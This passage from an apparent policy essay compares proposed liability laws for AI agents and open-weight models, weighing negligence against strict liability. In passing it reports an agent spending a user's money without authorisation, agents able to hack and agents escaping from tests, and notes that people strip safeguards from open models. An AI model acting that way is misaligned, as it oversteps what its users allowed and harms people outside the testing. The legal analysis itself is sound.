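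The Rhode Island bill divides the loss better. The user is liable if they could reasonably have foreseen what the agent would do, and otherwise the developer is. But the parties in every case would have to argue about what the user should have foreseen, and users will find that argument harder to win as reports of misbehaving agents accumulate. The bill also doesn't cover harm to the users themselves. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent someone's money without authorisation. That person would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

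### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, monitor their use or stop people from removing the safeguards. The person who runs a dangerous copy may be anonymous or penniless, so the victim may have nobody to sue unless the original developer is liable. But a developer that faces liability may stop publishing weights, and researchers and small businesses would then lose models that they can study and run cheaply.

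The AI LEAD Act protects the developer from liability for defects when someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. The ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable, for five years, for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe from the released model or a model derived from it. People remove safeguards from open models so often that a court would probably find it foreseeable. It is less clear which models the clause covers, because it refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the Act never properly defines.

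A time limit on liability is easier to defend for a released AI model than for a released python. A five-year-old model may add little to what criminals can already get elsewhere, whereas a python released in 1985 may have descendants that are just as dangerous. But five years is a guess, and a better test would compare the released model with others in circulation, similar to the American rule for escaped animals that rejoin a native population. However, liability that ends on a fixed date is much easier to insure.

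Neither approach compensates victims if the developer is small, bankrupt or out of reach. Requiring the developer to provide a deposit or an insurance policy before it publishes the weights would do more for victims than a longer period of liability, but it would also prevent some careful developers from publishing because they couldn't afford it.

### Negligence as the alternative

The best case for staying with negligence is that it works in the incident people are worried about, because Hugging Face could use the warnings OpenAI had as evidence of negligence. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed building on negligence with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they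 knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. People who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage or loss.

This fault-based bill would remove the need to prove intention, which is the main obstacle to a claim by Hugging Face under the existing statute. A company in its position might therefore recover more under the bill than under the ARCH Act, whose strict liability would not apply to it.

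Shavell proved that negligence also gives developers with little money a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. A legislature can also make fault easier to prove without removing the requirement to prove it. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove what happened inside a laboratory they have no access to, but the European directive addresses much of that problem by requiring disclosure and presuming a defect when the defendant refuses.

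Disclosure does not help if the records show that the developer did everything it should have. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing when its agent escaped anyway, and it would have no financial reason to run fewer dangerous tests. If reasonable safeguards would prevent nearly all escapes, strict liability adds little except lawsuits over the rest. But if agents keep escaping from well-run tests, a negligence rule leaves the losses with people who had no part in the testing and no way to protect themselves.
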